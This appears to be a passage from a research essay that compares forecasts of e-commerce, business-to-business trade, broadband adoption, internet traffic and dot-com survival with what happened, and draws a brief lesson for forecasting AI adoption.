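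The good results for 2008 owe something to luck. Forrester expected growth of 17% that year, then 15%, 14%, 12% and 11%. The recession cut actual growth to 4% in 2008 and 3% in 2009, and then sales grew by 18%, 18% and 16%. Comscore's *U.S. Retail E-Commerce Declines 3 Percent in Q4 2008 versus Year Ago* (2009) recorded the first quarterly fall since the company began tracking online spending in 2001. Forrester didn't foresee the recession, but it also underestimated growth afterwards, so the errors partly cancelled. A forecast can therefore have a ratio near 1 even if the forecaster didn't understand what was going to happen.

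Forrester's 1998 forecast of total online sales in 2003 was within about 5% of the firm's later count, but it was too low for travel and somewhat too high for everything else. Internet News reported that Forrester expected nearly $30 billion of travel sales, and the outcome was about $42 billion. Forrester did better on the number of shoppers. It expected more than 40 million US households to shop online by 2003. Its later forecast of 63 million by 2008, with nearly five million new ones a year, implies that the number in 2003 was about 39 million.

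### Recent growth and the next forecast

In August 2000 the firms blamed their low 1997 forecasts on cheap computers and heavy marketing, but Jupiter's forecasting director, Vipul Patel, also told Richtmyer that the firm had always made "relatively sober, conservative forecasts". That approach had left Jupiter's forecast too low by a factor of nearly two.

*What's Ahead for Retail and the Internet?*, an IT World Canada article based on Forrester's November 1998 report, describes why the firm expected growth to continue. In what Forrester called the retail growth spiral, more online shoppers lead more retailers to open online stores and offer more kinds of goods, which draws in more shoppers. Forrester had interviewed 100 online merchants and found that sales were at least double what they had projected a year earlier. It then modelled eleven categories of goods, using its own consumer surveys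 and official data on household spending.

The spiral was real, but nothing in the theory indicates when it will slow down. New shoppers become harder to find once the keen ones have joined, and people don't buy twice as many books just because twice as many websites sell them. Forrester expected growth to slow from over 100% a year to about 55%, but it slowed far more than that. The firm also expected sales of groceries and other everyday goods to rise from $703 million in 1998 to more than $19 billion in 2003, even though it said in the same report that nobody had a workable way to deliver them.

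Forrester's forecasts also stayed high after confidence in online retail fell. In late 2000, when many online retailers were failing, as Forrester had predicted, the firm raised its estimate for that year's sales by 16%, from $38.6 billion to $44.8 billion, and credited the same network effect. Its forecast of $269 billion for 2005, which included purchases through televisions and mobile devices, has the highest forecast ratio in the table. It was about 1.5 times even the firm's own later count. In the official series, sales grew by 23% in 2001.

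During the boom, forecasters roughly projected recent growth forward at a reduced rate. They expected low growth in 1997 and very high growth once sales had surged. But recent growth can't explain the forecasts of the 2010s. Sales grew by 18% in both 2010 and 2011, and Forrester still expected about 10% a year in 2012, as it did in nearly every forecast of the decade. The more likely reason is that its analysts thought online shopping was maturing and growth had to level off. One of them, Carrie Johnson, had said as much in E-Commerce Times' *Online Sales Top $100 Billion*, after growth of 51% in 2003: "We keep waiting for the natural leveling out of online sales growth". Growth still hadn't levelled off in 2018, when *Online Retail Forecast, 2018 To 2023 (US)* (Wu, 2018) reported that it had sped up to 16%.

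So Forrester relied too much on the idea of self-feeding growth in 2000, and too much on the idea of a mature market in the 2010s. Both ideas are sensible in general, but the analysts had no way to tell how close online shopping was to its ceiling. Sales figures alone don't show this while growth is still fast.

### Joel Steckel's dissent

ClickZ's *Consumer E-Commerce Growth Expectations May Be Unrealistic* reported a 2000 study by Joel Steckel, a marketing professor at New York University who had a method for estimating the ceiling on online purchasing. He expected online purchasing to grow by about 50% in 2000, 30% a year for the next year or two, and 20% for a year or two after that. Dataquest, part of the research firm Gartner, was projecting that online shopping revenue would rise more than tenfold by 2003.

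Steckel used a diffusion model, the standard tool in marketing for forecasting how many people will try a new product. A small group of innovators buys first, prompted by advertising and the news. They tell others, who tell others in turn, until everybody who is ever going to buy has bought. The best-known version, named after the marketing scholar Frank Bass, puts this in one line:

new buyers = (p + q × N/m) × (m − N)

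Here N is the number of people who have already bought, m is the number who eventually will, p is the influence of the media, and q is the influence of other buyers. The part with q is a growth spiral much like Forrester's. The difference is the last bracket, which shrinks as the pool of future buyers runs out. Someone who used only the first bracket would keep predicting explosive growth until the growth stopped.

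The result depends heavily on m. Steckel argued that online shopping was limited by the number of people with a computer, and that computer ownership was already slowing. He also forecast the number of buyers rather than dollar sales, because sales depend on both how many people buy and how much each spends, and a forecast of only one of these is more likely to be right.

If "a year or two" means two years each time, Steckel predicted growth of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% from 2001 to 2004. Census data show actual growth of 23%, 30%, 28% and 26%. Over the four years, he predicted that purchasing would multiply by 2.4, and sales multiplied by 2.6. Forrester's figures, $38.8 billion for 2000 and $184 billion for 2004, imply a multiple of 4.7. Dataquest's forecast was even further off, as sales multiplied by 3.3 rather than ten between the last quarter of 1999 and the last quarter of 2003.

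Steckel's forecast for 2000 was too low, as sales in the last quarter were 70% higher than a year earlier. His overall sales forecast was more accurate, but partly by accident, because his percentages seem to describe the number of buyers. Growth of 50%, 30%, 30% and 20% compounds to almost exactly a threefold increase, and ClickZ quotes him as expecting three times as many online buyers in four years. His percentages match the growth in dollars only if spending per buyer changed little, which his model didn't address.

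The Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania tracked the online purchases of a panel of more than 23,000 people. InternetNews' *Per Capita Online Spending Drops* (2000) reported Wharton's finding that spending per person was growing more slowly, and that 15% of the people who had bought online in 1997 didn't do so in 1998. An earlier projection from the panel, reported by Knowledge at Wharton, put online sales in 2000 at $29.2 billion, 8% above the official total. At about the same time, according to InternetNews' *Report Forecasts 784% Increase in Online Shopping Revenues*, eMarketer expected $14.8 billion for the whole world, little more than half of what Americans alone went on to spend.

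Both academic forecasts started from what people had bought rather than what companies said they planned to do. This may well be why they did better, but two good forecasts aren't enough to establish that, and other academics may have made bad ones that nobody remembers. Steckel's complaint about the research firms is easier to accept. He pointed out that they rarely explained their methods, because the methods were what they sold, so customers couldn't judge a forecast before the year it covered.

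### Trade between businesses

Forecasters expected online trade between businesses, such as a carmaker ordering steel or a hospital ordering gloves, to be much larger than online retail, and they raised their forecasts for it even faster. In mid-1997 Forrester predicted that US businesses would trade $327 billion over the internet in 2002. Eighteen months later, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Forrester* (1998), the firm thought growth had already exceeded that forecast and predicted $1.3 trillion for 2003. An undated release about software, apparently from before August 2000, gives Forrester's forecast for the same year as $1.8 trillion. By then the firm had also published *eMarketplaces Will Lead US Business eCommerce To $2.7 Trillion In 2004*.

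The most famous forecast came from Gartner in early 2000. Datamation reported that Gartner expected worldwide online trade between businesses to grow fiftyfold, from $145 billion in 1999 to $7.29 trillion in 2004. That would have been 7% of all sales in the world. ClickZ's *B2B E-Commerce* gives Gartner's forecasts for the years in between: $403 billion in 2000, $953 billion in 2001, $2.18 trillion in 2002 and $3.95 trillion in 2003. Gartner analyst Leah Knight attributed the growth to "investment financing, IT spending, and opportunistic euphoria".

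Other forecasts seemed to support Gartner's. E-Commerce Times' *Forecasters Fuel Feeding Frenzy on B2B Projections* extended two other firms' US forecasts to 2004, which gave $2.1 trillion and $3.7 trillion, and called Gartner's worldwide figure consistent with them. But these firms read each other's reports and talked to the same excited companies, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right. The agreement was also incomplete. In December 2000, MediaPost's *B2B better than not 2B* listed forecasts of all worldwide online commerce in 2004 that ranged from $963 billion to $4 trillion.

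Gartner put the actual value of online business trade in 2000 at $433 billion, slightly more than it had predicted. When the economy turned down, it lowered its forecasts for later years only modestly. Multichannel Merchant's *B-to-B E-Commerce Projections Lowered* reported that the figure for 2004 had gone from $7.3 trillion to $6.0 trillion, and that Gartner now expected $8.5 trillion in 2005. Pinsent Masons' *B2B e-commerce to reach $8.5 trillion in 2005* explains that Gartner started from an outside estimate of all sales in the world, which had dropped by 16% for 2005. Gartner cut its own figure for 2004 by 18%, so it was still assuming that roughly the same share of trade would move online. That assumption was the bold part of the forecast, and a bigger problem than the weaker economy.

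### Why nobody can score the business forecasts cleanly

The Census Bureau's official count of US online trade between businesses in 2004, the obvious benchmark, was $1.82 trillion, later revised to $1.89 trillion. Gartner had expected $2.84 trillion for North America, according to InternetNews' *B2B Outlook in 2004*, and Forrester had expected $2.7 trillion for the United States. Against the revised count, the forecast ratios would be about 1.5 and 1.4, better than those of most retail forecasts of the same year.

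The official total includes a great deal of trade that had nothing to do with the internet boom. Large companies had for years sent each other orders and invoices by electronic data interchange (EDI), a standard format that lets one firm's computer pass documents directly to another's. Most of this trade ran over private networks, but the Census Bureau counts it as e-commerce. Gartner counted only orders completed over the internet and explicitly excluded private networks. Forrester also required the final order to go over the internet.

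The U.S. Census Bureau found that EDI made up 85% of wholesalers' online sales in 2004, excluding manufacturers' own sales branches. If the same share held for all trade between businesses, the official total without EDI was only about $280 billion, and the forecasts were roughly ten times too high. But removing all EDI subtracts too much, because some of it ran over the internet and Gartner would have counted it. The bureau also didn't ask manufacturers about EDI, although they accounted for more than half of the official total. The true ratio of forecast to actual trade is therefore somewhere between 1.4 and 10, too wide a range to say much about how accurate the forecasts were.

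The bureau also left out whole industries, including farming, mining, utilities and construction. Even if all EDI counted, these industries would have needed about $800 billion of internet orders to bring Forrester's ratio down to 1. That seems very unlikely, so the forecasts were almost certainly too high, though nobody can say by how much.

Gartner expected online trade to double roughly every year from 2000 to 2004, but online shipments by US manufacturers grew by an average of 7.5% a year. Companies also do not seem to have been moving rapidly from private networks to the internet, a shift that would have left the total almost unchanged. EDI's share of wholesalers' online sales was the same in 2003 and 2004, and the U.S. Census Bureau still put it at 83.5% in 2005. Gartner's analyst Lauren Shu gave a good reason for this in 2001, when she said that the old systems worked and were deeply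 embedded in how companies did business.

A December 1999 forecast by the Boston Consulting Group allows a fairer test. It predicted that US online trade between businesses would reach $2.8 trillion in 2003. ClickZ described this as more than $2 trillion over the internet plus nearly $800 million through EDI, but "million" must be a slip for "billion", because otherwise the parts don't add up. The forecast therefore included EDI, the old private links between businesses, as the official total does. The Census Bureau's figure for 2003 is $1.60 trillion, so the forecast was 1.75 times the official figure. Counting the industries missing from the Census figure would lower that ratio a little. The forecast was much too high, but by far less than a factor of ten.

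At the other end of the range, if about 15% of official online trade in 2003 went through something other than EDI, that trade was worth roughly $240 billion. In that case, Forrester's original 1997 forecast of $327 billion for 2002, which the firm dropped because trade was growing faster than predicted, may have been closer to the truth than any of the trillion-dollar forecasts that replaced it.

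Forecasters also expected much of the online trade between companies to pass through electronic marketplaces, websites where many buyers and sellers in an industry could meet, compare prices and hold auctions. Gartner put the marketplaces' share in 2004 at 37%, or $2.71 trillion. Forrester put it at 53% in the United States and expected it to pass 70% in some industries.

These shares rested partly on what executives said they would do. In February 2000, Forrester polled more than 500 corporate leaders at its own conference on online business trade and found that 71% planned to connect their business to such marketplaces by 2001. Enthusiasts were surely over-represented at the conference. Forrester's analyst Steven Kafka admitted that most firms expected to join but weren't sure how they would take part. Executives who planned to join hadn't committed to moving any particular orders away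 from their long-standing suppliers.

By August 2001 the plans had mostly not turned into trade. eWeek's *eFiles* (2001) reported eMarketer's finding that companies still did most of their online buying directly from suppliers' websites. Gartner conceded that marketplaces had handled only a small fraction of online trade in 2000, and now expected the private marketplaces that intermediaries were building to matter only from 2003. The official figures don't show what share of online trade the marketplaces reached in 2004, because the Census Bureau's report on that year left out electronic markets in wholesale trade, the businesses that Gartner and Forrester had expected to take over.

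## Forecasts of internet users, traffic and broadband

Early forecasts of internet use could be badly wrong, even though household internet connections are easier to count than online sales. In 1995 Forrester predicted that 34.9 million people worldwide would be using the internet by 1998. According to Schwartz's list of bad predictions, which Elon University preserves, the actual number was over 100 million, so the ratio of forecast to actual was below 0.35. Schwartz mocked the precision of "34.9" and found it odd that the forecast was too low, since technology forecasts are supposed to be too high. If the number of users was roughly doubling each year, it reached 34.9 million about a year and a half earlier than Forrester predicted.

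Forecasts of home broadband were much better. Broadband is an internet connection far faster than one through a telephone modem, usually over a cable television line or, with a technology called DSL, an ordinary phone line. Forecasters mainly used the adoption curve.

### Adoption curves

An adoption curve shows what share of households has a product, year by year. It usually looks like a stretched S, with growth that is slow, then fast, then slow again, as in Steckel's model of online shoppers. In Telektronikk's *Telecommunications Forecasting*, a 2004 special issue of a journal published by the Norwegian phone company Telenor, Lawrence Vanston and Ray Hodges of the consultancy Technology Futures describe two versions:

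Gompertz: F(t) = exp(−exp(−b(t − a)))

Fisher-Pry (a logistic curve): F(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(t − a)))

F is the share of households that have adopted by year t, a is the year when the share rises fastest, and b sets the pace. The Fisher-Pry curve is symmetrical and rises fastest at 50% adoption, while the Gompertz curve rises fastest at 37% and then takes much longer to reach the remaining households. The parameter b also has a different meaning in each formula. On a Fisher-Pry curve, F grows at a proportional rate of b(1 − F), which hardly falls until a good part of the market has adopted. On a Gompertz curve, the rate is −b ln F, which falls steeply from the start.

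Vanston and Hodges generally use Fisher-Pry when firms replace old equipment with something better and cheaper, and Gompertz for consumer products.

About 10% of US households had broadband at the end of 2001. Rearranging the Gompertz formula shows how long it takes to get from one share to another:

years = [ln(−ln F₁) − ln(−ln F₂)] / b

For a rise from 10% to 50%, the part in brackets is 1.20. The rise takes six years and ends in late 2007 if b is 0.20, or takes under four years and ends in autumn 2005 if b is 0.32.

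Both values come from the history of other products. In 2002, Vanston's *Residential Broadband Forecasts* listed b for earlier consumer technologies, ranging from 0.10 for personal computers to 0.32 for television, with an average of 0.20. That average is a base rate with the earlier products as its reference class, so a forecaster can use it without knowing anything about broadband.

### Technology Futures' record

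Technology Futures made its first forecast in 1997, when hardly anybody had broadband at home, and assumed that b would be 0.20. Many people thought the forecast was too optimistic, but it turned out to be much too low. In 2000 the firm published a base forecast with b at 0.21 and a high forecast with b at 0.32. The actual figure for the end of 2001 fell about halfway between the two. The firm published a new pair of forecasts in 2002.

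Census Bureau surveys found broadband in 9.1% of homes in September 2001, 19.9% in October 2003 and 50.8% in October 2007. The table's figures for 2002 and 2004 are interpolated along a Gompertz curve.

| | Base forecast (2002) | High forecast (2002) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of homes, end of 2002 | about 15% | over 20% | about 15% |
| Share of homes, 2004 | over 30% | – | about 29% at year-end |
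| Year broadband reached half of homes | 2008 | 2005 | 2007 |

The base forecast was very close for 2002 and 2004 but put the halfway mark about a year too late. The high forecast put it two years too early. Pew Research Center surveys of adults suggest the same year for the halfway mark, with home broadband at 47% in early 2007 and 55% in spring 2008.

The two forecasts differed mainly in the choice of curve. Both curves fitted the data up to 2001, and Vanston thought that the truth might lie somewhere in between. The high forecast used Fisher-Pry, on the theory that people who were already online would swap a slow connection for a fast one without much fuss. But the Census surveys imply a Gompertz b of 0.19 from 2001 to 2003, 0.22 from 2003 to 2007, and 0.20 from then until October 2009, when 63.5% of homes had broadband. All three are close to the average for older products. Technology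 Futures' own fit to broadband's first few years had given 0.25, so the base rate predicted the rest of the decade better than broadband's own short history did. (The firm fitted different data from the Census surveys, which may explain part of the difference.)

Judging by these figures, the 1997 forecast assumed about the right pace of growth, so it was probably too low mainly because its curve started too late.

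People at the time read the same numbers very differently. Howe (2002) wrote in *Excess Haunts Internet Sector* that only about 13 million American homes had signed up for broadband, and that millions of others saw no compelling reason to pay $40 or $50 a month for it. Those 13 million homes were about 12% of households, roughly in line with the base forecast.

Technology Futures' record probably looks better than it was, because the firm chose which forecasts to retell. Vanston and Hodges say they picked their forecasts partly because they were good examples, although they include a 1989 scenario that didn't happen, in which phone companies quickly laid fibre to sell video. Fildes's review of the field, *Telecommunications demand*, found that researchers had done little to test adoption models against later data. The same formulas may have produced many bad forecasts that nobody has scored.

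### How fast a connection people would need

Technology Futures did worse at forecasting speed. Vanston assumed that the speed people needed would double every two years, as modem speeds had from 1980 to the mid-1990s. On that basis, 1.5 megabits per second (Mb/s) would satisfy a typical user until about 2005, 6 Mb/s until about 2010 and 24 Mb/s until 2015, after which people would need 100 Mb/s.

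One way to score this is by the minimum speed that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, counts as adequate broadband. It was 4 Mb/s in 2010, 25 Mb/s from 2015 and 100 Mb/s from 2024. By this measure, the need for 24 Mb/s came about five years late and the need for 100 Mb/s about nine years late, for delay ratios of roughly 1.6 and 1.7. Regulators raise such thresholds in occasional jumps, so actual needs may have grown somewhat sooner. But growth had certainly slowed. Doubling every two years from 100 Mb/s in 2015 would have led to 3,200 Mb/s by 2025. That year, ISE Magazine's *How did Broadband Predictions for 2025 Turn Out?* (2025) quoted advice that a household of four could most likely manage with 100 Mb/s.

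The computer industry wanted much faster progress. A group of chief executives from companies including Dell, IBM and Intel said half of US homes should be able to get 100 Mb/s by the end of 2003. TechNet, another industry group, called for affordable 100 Mb/s connections to 100 million homes and small businesses by 2010. Vanston thought the country was highly unlikely to meet these goals, and he was right. In 2010 the FCC adopted nearly the same target as TechNet, 100 million homes at 100 Mb/s, with a deadline of 2020. The industry groups were asking for a policy, so it would be unfair to score their targets as forecasts, although newspaper readers could easily have taken them that way.

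### Forecasts for Europe

Kjell Stordahl of Telenor reviewed forecasts of home broadband in Western Europe for the same issue of Telektronikk. Two came from Delphi surveys, in which experts give estimates and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. In 1994, before home broadband was on sale, a panel of 100 experts from ten countries expected 14% of homes to have it by 2005 and 20% by 2010. In the 1997 survey, the forecasts were 18% by 2005 and 48.5% by 2010.

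Both surveys underestimated broadband adoption. Stordahl estimated that 15% of homes had broadband by mid-2004, and that almost 19% would by the end of the year. In 2010 the EU's statistics office, Eurostat, found that 61% of EU households had it, a figure that includes poorer eastern countries the forecasts had left out. The forecast ratios for 2010 are about 0.3 for the 1994 survey and 0.8 for the 1997 one. The 1997 panel was, however, too optimistic about very fast connections of 25 Mb/s.

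Commercial forecasts from 2000 to 2004 were mostly too low as well. Stordahl thinks the early ones relied too much on North America, where cable modems dominated, and so missed the growth of DSL. In April 2004 Jupiter expected broadband growth in Europe to peak at the end of that year, with about 19% of homes connected. Growth on a logistic curve peaks at half the ceiling, so this forecast implies a ceiling of about 38%. Yet the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark and Switzerland had already reached about 35%, counting business connections, and their growth was still speeding up.

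Stordahl expected broadband to reach close to 50% of homes in 2008, and Eurostat's figure for the whole EU that year was 48%. He had worked on the European Commission projects whose forecasts he praised, so he was partly judging his own work, but the later data support him. Jupiter and Forrester had predicted far too much online shopping in 2000, and by 2003 they were predicting too little European broadband. Their errors seem to reflect the mood of the time more than a fixed habit of optimism.

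### Elton's case that demand was unpredictable

Elton (1991), in *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services*, argued that forecasts like these were impossible. He was writing about planned two-way networks that could carry video. He thought nobody could say with any confidence whether new services would attract enough customers to pay for them.

Video conferencing had a discouraging history. Companies had developed it as a substitute for business travel, and they committed a lot of money before laboratory research showed that seeing the other person added much less than they had assumed. In 1989 audio conferencing still earned nearly twice as much as two-way video.

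Elton also objected to forecasting by analogy, the method behind the figure of 0.20. Radio, television and the video recorder all succeeded, so their average pace shows how fast a product spreads if people want it, but not whether people will want a new one. The method therefore gives at best an upper limit. Multiplying the forecast by the chance of success doesn't help much. If a service has an even chance of failing, actual demand will probably never equal half the forecast. And managers who want money for a project rarely tell their superiors that its chance of success is 40%. So Elton expected most forecasts to predict success, even though he expected most new services to fail at first.

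The success of home broadband, which the expert surveys of the 1990s underestimated, doesn't refute Elton. Many broadband customers already used the web over a slow modem, so by 1997 forecasters could treat broadband as an upgrade for people they could count. In 1991 the web was new and had hardly any users, and Elton expected some of the important new services to come from outside companies that nobody could identify in advance. The 1994 survey is better evidence against him, because its experts foresaw substantial demand before the product existed. But their forecast for 2010 was off by a factor of three, and a phone company that had built its network for 20% of homes would have had to start again.

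### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

The worst forecasts of internet traffic started from the false claim that traffic was already doubling every 100 days. *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* (Dreazen, Wall Street Journal, 2002) traces the figure to a 1997 paper by the software company Inktomi, which quoted it as an estimate by the chief scientist of UUNet, a large internet carrier owned by WorldCom. The US Commerce Department repeated the figure in 1998. As late as September 2000, a UUNet executive said that usage had doubled every three months for five years, which would be growth by a factor of about a million.

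Odlyzko, who worked at AT&T's research laboratory, used simple arithmetic in *Internet growth* to show that traffic couldn't have been doubling every three months. That rate means growing 16-fold a year, or almost 17 million-fold from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000. Good public measurements showed that the main US network carried about 15 terabytes a month in late 1994. At the claimed rate, traffic by the end of 2000 would have been about 1.5 million bits per second for each of 500 million users, day and night. Most users had modems that ran at 28,000 bits per second at best, and they typically used them for less than an hour a day.

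Internet traffic did double about every 100 days for a short time, growing roughly 100-fold over 1995 and 1996. After that, it roughly doubled each year. From December 1996 to December 2000 it grew between 13-fold and 23-fold, whereas doubling every 100 days would have meant about 25,000-fold growth. Extending the 100-day rate over those four years would have overestimated growth by a factor of more than 1,000, a far larger error than in any forecast of online shopping.

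UUNet's executives may have been talking about capacity rather than traffic. Odlyzko concluded in 2010 that from 1997 to 2001 they mostly meant the capacity of their own network. According to Odlyzko, UUNet's chief scientist said in late 2000 that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold. WorldCom officials told Dreazen that they had never meant to mislead anyone.

Separating the number of users from the traffic per user also shows that the claim was implausible. According to Vanston and Hodges, Technology Futures estimated in a 1999 study that traffic per user was growing by about 57% a year. At that rate, the number of users would have had to grow eightfold every year for total traffic to double every 100 days. If the 100 million users in 1998 had multiplied that quickly, there would have been more internet users than people in the world by 2000.

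The claim lasted partly because traffic data were secret. As a monopoly, AT&T published its traffic figures to persuade regulators to approve expansion. Hecht explains in *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference* that after AT&T's break-up in 1984, competing carriers kept such figures to themselves, so none of them knew the total traffic.

Many engineers knew the claim was false, though. Veterans of large carriers told Odlyzko in 2010 that they had been sure of this by the late 1990s. Some had kept quiet out of loyalty to colleagues at UUNet, and the claim also helped them get money for equipment. At the end of 2000, Odlyzko told managers at AT&T's internet business that total traffic was only doubling each year. Their own traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so they were gaining market share. To Odlyzko's surprise, many of them seemed disappointed,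 apparently in part because appearing to fall behind had been a good argument for a bigger budget.

Odlyzko's own rule didn't last either. He proposed a new version of Moore's law, the pattern of steady improvement in computer chips, in which data traffic naturally doubles about once a year. He gave no end date. But *Five Blind Men and the Internet* (2025), which measured traffic at the exchange points where networks meet, found growth of 23.4% in 2023 and 16.9% in 2024. Odlyzko was right about his own time because he had measured it, but he too expected fast growth to continue for longer than it did.

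### Too much fibre

Carriers and their investors spent heavily in response to this growth. The total length of long-distance optical fibre, which carries data as pulses of light, grew fivefold from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, according to Odlyzko. In June 2001 Deseret News reported that companies had laid 100 million miles of fibre around the world in two years, at a cost of $35 billion. Capacity could have grown enormously even without new cable, because engineers were also learning to send many colours of light through one fibre at once. On the busiest routes, systems carried 2.5 gigabits per second in the mid-1990s, and by early 1998 the equipment maker Lucent was promising 400 gigabits per second by the end of the year.

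Data from SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, suggest that cheap capacity does not create its own demand, contrary to some investors' hopes. The network's link to the United States was badly congested in 1998, but when SWITCH tripled the link's capacity that December, traffic rose only briefly above its usual growth trend, Odlyzko found. From 1996 to early 2001, the link's capacity grew by 165% a year and its traffic by a steady 88%.

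By 2002, only 2.7% of the fibre installed in the United States was in use, according to figures quoted by Dreazen, and bandwidth prices had fallen by an average of 65% in each of the previous two years. More than 60 telecom companies had gone bankrupt, according to Communications of the ACM. Some analysts told the Berkeley Daily Planet (2002) that there was no glut, because companies lay spare fibre on purpose to avoid digging up the streets again, and only the fibre already in use on major routes should count. Estimates depended heavily on the method. Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* reported that Merrill Lynch's estimate of the share of US capacity in use rose from 3% in 2001 to 10.7% in 2002.

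The consultancy TeleChoice went further and forecast that traffic would use up most of the available bandwidth on major US routes within three years, according to eWeek. But the glut was real. Companies laid comparatively little new fibre for most of the following decade, and much of the old fibre stayed unused, though some busy routes may well have filled up.

The telecom boom and bust had causes besides false traffic figures. In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) call market forecasts of the period "highly inaccurate", but argue that the boom and bust make sense only in light of changes in technology and regulation. New competitors and cheap loans might have led companies to overbuild even if everybody had known how fast traffic was growing. They would probably have overbuilt much less, though, since traffic that doubles each year takes far longer to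 fill a network than traffic that grows more than tenfold a year.

### Why household adoption was easier to forecast

A share of households can't go above 100%, so a forecaster who expects too much growth soon runs into an obvious limit, but traffic and spending have no such limit. They are also products of several quantities, which was Steckel's reason for forecasting buyers rather than sales. A forecaster who is 30% too high on each of the number of users, the time each user spends online and the data per hour will be 120% too high on total traffic. Technology Futures' 2002 paper shows the difference, because the same analyst predicted both kinds of quantity. His base forecast of households was nearly right, but the speeds, which he assumed would keep doubling, took about 1.6 or 1.7 times as long to arrive as he expected.

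Better data also helped broadband forecasts. Anyone could check a forecast of broadband households against public surveys within a year or two, but carriers kept their traffic data private.

However, adoption was easy to forecast only once it was under way. Forrester's 1995 forecast of users, Technology Futures' 1997 forecast and both Delphi surveys came before or near the start of rapid growth, and all were too low. For AI, this suggests that forecasts of how many firms will use a product that is already spreading are more trustworthy than forecasts of AI revenue or of the adoption of products that don't exist yet.

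The adoption of a whole technology is also easier to forecast than one company's share of it. ISE Magazine compared more recent forecasts for 2025 with what happened. In 2018 an industry research group predicted 1.3 billion connections to 5G mobile networks, and there were 2.25 billion. In 2019 a trade association predicted that half of US homes would have access to fibre, and 56.5% did. In documents from 2017, the satellite internet company Starlink expected to have 40 million subscribers, and it had about 5 million.

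## Forecasts of which companies would win

A forecast of winners names the companies or products that will survive in a market or come to lead it. This is usually harder than forecasting the whole market. A company's sales are the size of the market times the company's share, and a forecaster can be wrong about both:

log error for the company = log error for the market + log error for the share

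The two errors sometimes cancel, but even a perfect forecast of the market does nothing to reduce the error in the share.

Market shares also have to add up to 100%. If ten online toy shops each plan to win a quarter of the market, at least six of them must fall short, even if the market grows as they all expect. Each plan may look reasonable on its own. Cornell and Damodaran (2020) argue in *The Big Market Delusion* that big markets attract overconfident founders and venture capitalists (investors who buy stakes in young companies), who together overprice the companies as a group, and that a correction follows.

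The eventual winner may also not exist yet when a forecast is made. Newegg, an online electronics shop, opened in 2001, so somebody who studied every online shop in 2000 would have missed it. By 2005 it was the second-largest American retailer that sold only online, according to strategy+business' *Lessons of the Last Bubble*.

In *You Won't Pick the Next Amazon*, a 2026 Excess Returns interview, Damodaran recalls that the winning companies weren't obvious in 1999 and blames selective memory for the impression that they were.

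### Forrester's forecast that most online retailers would close

It may be easier to predict how many companies will fail than which ones. In April 2000, a few weeks after the Nasdaq peaked, Forrester predicted that weak finances, competition and fleeing investors would drive most dot-com retailers out of business by 2001. It expected sellers of books, software and flowers to consolidate by the autumn, sellers of pet supplies, toys and electronics to collapse before the holiday season, and clothing and furniture sites to last until 2002. It expected retailers with physical shops or mail-order catalogues to survive.

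The best data on what happened come from Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006), in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era*. They started with 1,142 funding requests to a single venture capital fund. They dropped companies that weren't internet businesses or never had a working website with something to sell, and followed the remaining 788 through 2004. The sample included firms that the fund turned down, so it wasn't limited to companies that investors liked.

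The table shows how many had closed. The last column combines the study's figures for firms that started before 2000, the closest match to the companies Forrester was writing about.

| By the end of | Closed, all 788 firms | Closed, firms started before 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 6% | 9% |
| 2001 | 20% | 22% |
| 2002 | 32% | 32% |
| 2003 | 41% | 38% |
| 2004 | 52% | 45% |

Forrester predicted that most of the firms would close, but only 22% had by the end of 2001. More than half of the older firms were still operating at the end of 2004, so the delay ratio is at least 2.7.

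A serious problem with this comparison is that only 18% of the firms, about 142, planned to make money as retailers. For most of them to have closed by the end of 2001, retailers would have had to account for at least 45% of all closures in the sample. This is possible, since shops had to pay for stock and warehouses, but it would be much higher than their share of the firms. The study also counts the 57 firms bought by other companies as surviving. Even if all 57 were older firms bought by the end of 2001, counting them as closed would raise the share that closed from 22% to only 35%.

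A base rate would have done better. Goldfarb and colleagues compare their firms with earlier industries, using exit rates that Kenneth Simons had compiled in 1995. About 15% of American carmakers left the business each year in the 1900s, and television makers left at the same rate in the early 1950s. At 15% a year, about 24% of online firms would have closed between April 2000 and the end of 2001, very close to the actual 22%. The worst shakeout in the comparison was among tyre makers in 1921, when 30% left in a year, and even that rate gives only 45%. (Penicillin makers left at about 6% a year, so the choice of industry matters here too.)

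Forrester was right that many well-known shops were in trouble. The toy seller eToys went bankrupt in 2001, as did the online grocer Webvan. But its list of likely survivors had no obvious place for Amazon, which began as a bookseller with no shops or catalogue and became the leader in online retail. Most people still remember the period much as Forrester predicted it. According to the strategy+business article, when people were asked informally what share of dot-coms had failed, they usually said around 90%.

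### The race to get big fast

Investors also forecast winners when they decided which companies to fund. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that in the late 1990s many of them followed the same theory, "Get Big Fast", which held that the first company to grow large would keep its market for good, so it made sense to lose money on advertising and warehouses at first. In November 1999 Toby Lenk, the chief executive of eToys, dismissed Toys "R" Us and Wal-Mart as rivals because "We have first mover advantage".

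The authors explain the theory's spread with a model of herding:

- Each venture capitalist has some private evidence about whether a business should start big or small, and can also see what other venture capitalists fund.
- After enough big bets in a row, it becomes reasonable to ignore one's own evidence and copy the others. From then on, further big bets contain no new information, though they look like agreement.
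- The herd keeps going until results arrive. In 1998 people judged online shops by their sales and visitors, so the question of profit stayed open until after the Christmas season of 1999.
- Outside investors then pull their money out altogether, because they can't tell which venture capitalists have learned from the failures.

If this is right, the apparent consensus about winners in 1999 rested on much less evidence than the number of believers suggested. The record of the funded companies is consistent with this. About 52% of the firms with venture capital survived through 2004, compared with 47% of those that had raised no private investment, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Venture capitalists aim for large returns rather than survival, and might close a business that its founder would have kept as a modest living. But investors also lost 44.5% a year on the firms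 that had raised at least $3 million and had closed or been sold by the time of the study.

Goldfarb and colleagues also argue that the dot-com boom produced too few companies. They think founders who believed in first-mover advantage stayed out of markets where a company was already operating, so the firms that did start faced little competition and survived at a high rate. They admit that this survival rate is their only direct evidence.

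This argument is hard to accept because a small website costs very little to keep open, and many of the survivors may have stayed open only for that reason.

### Low revenue forecasts and high share prices

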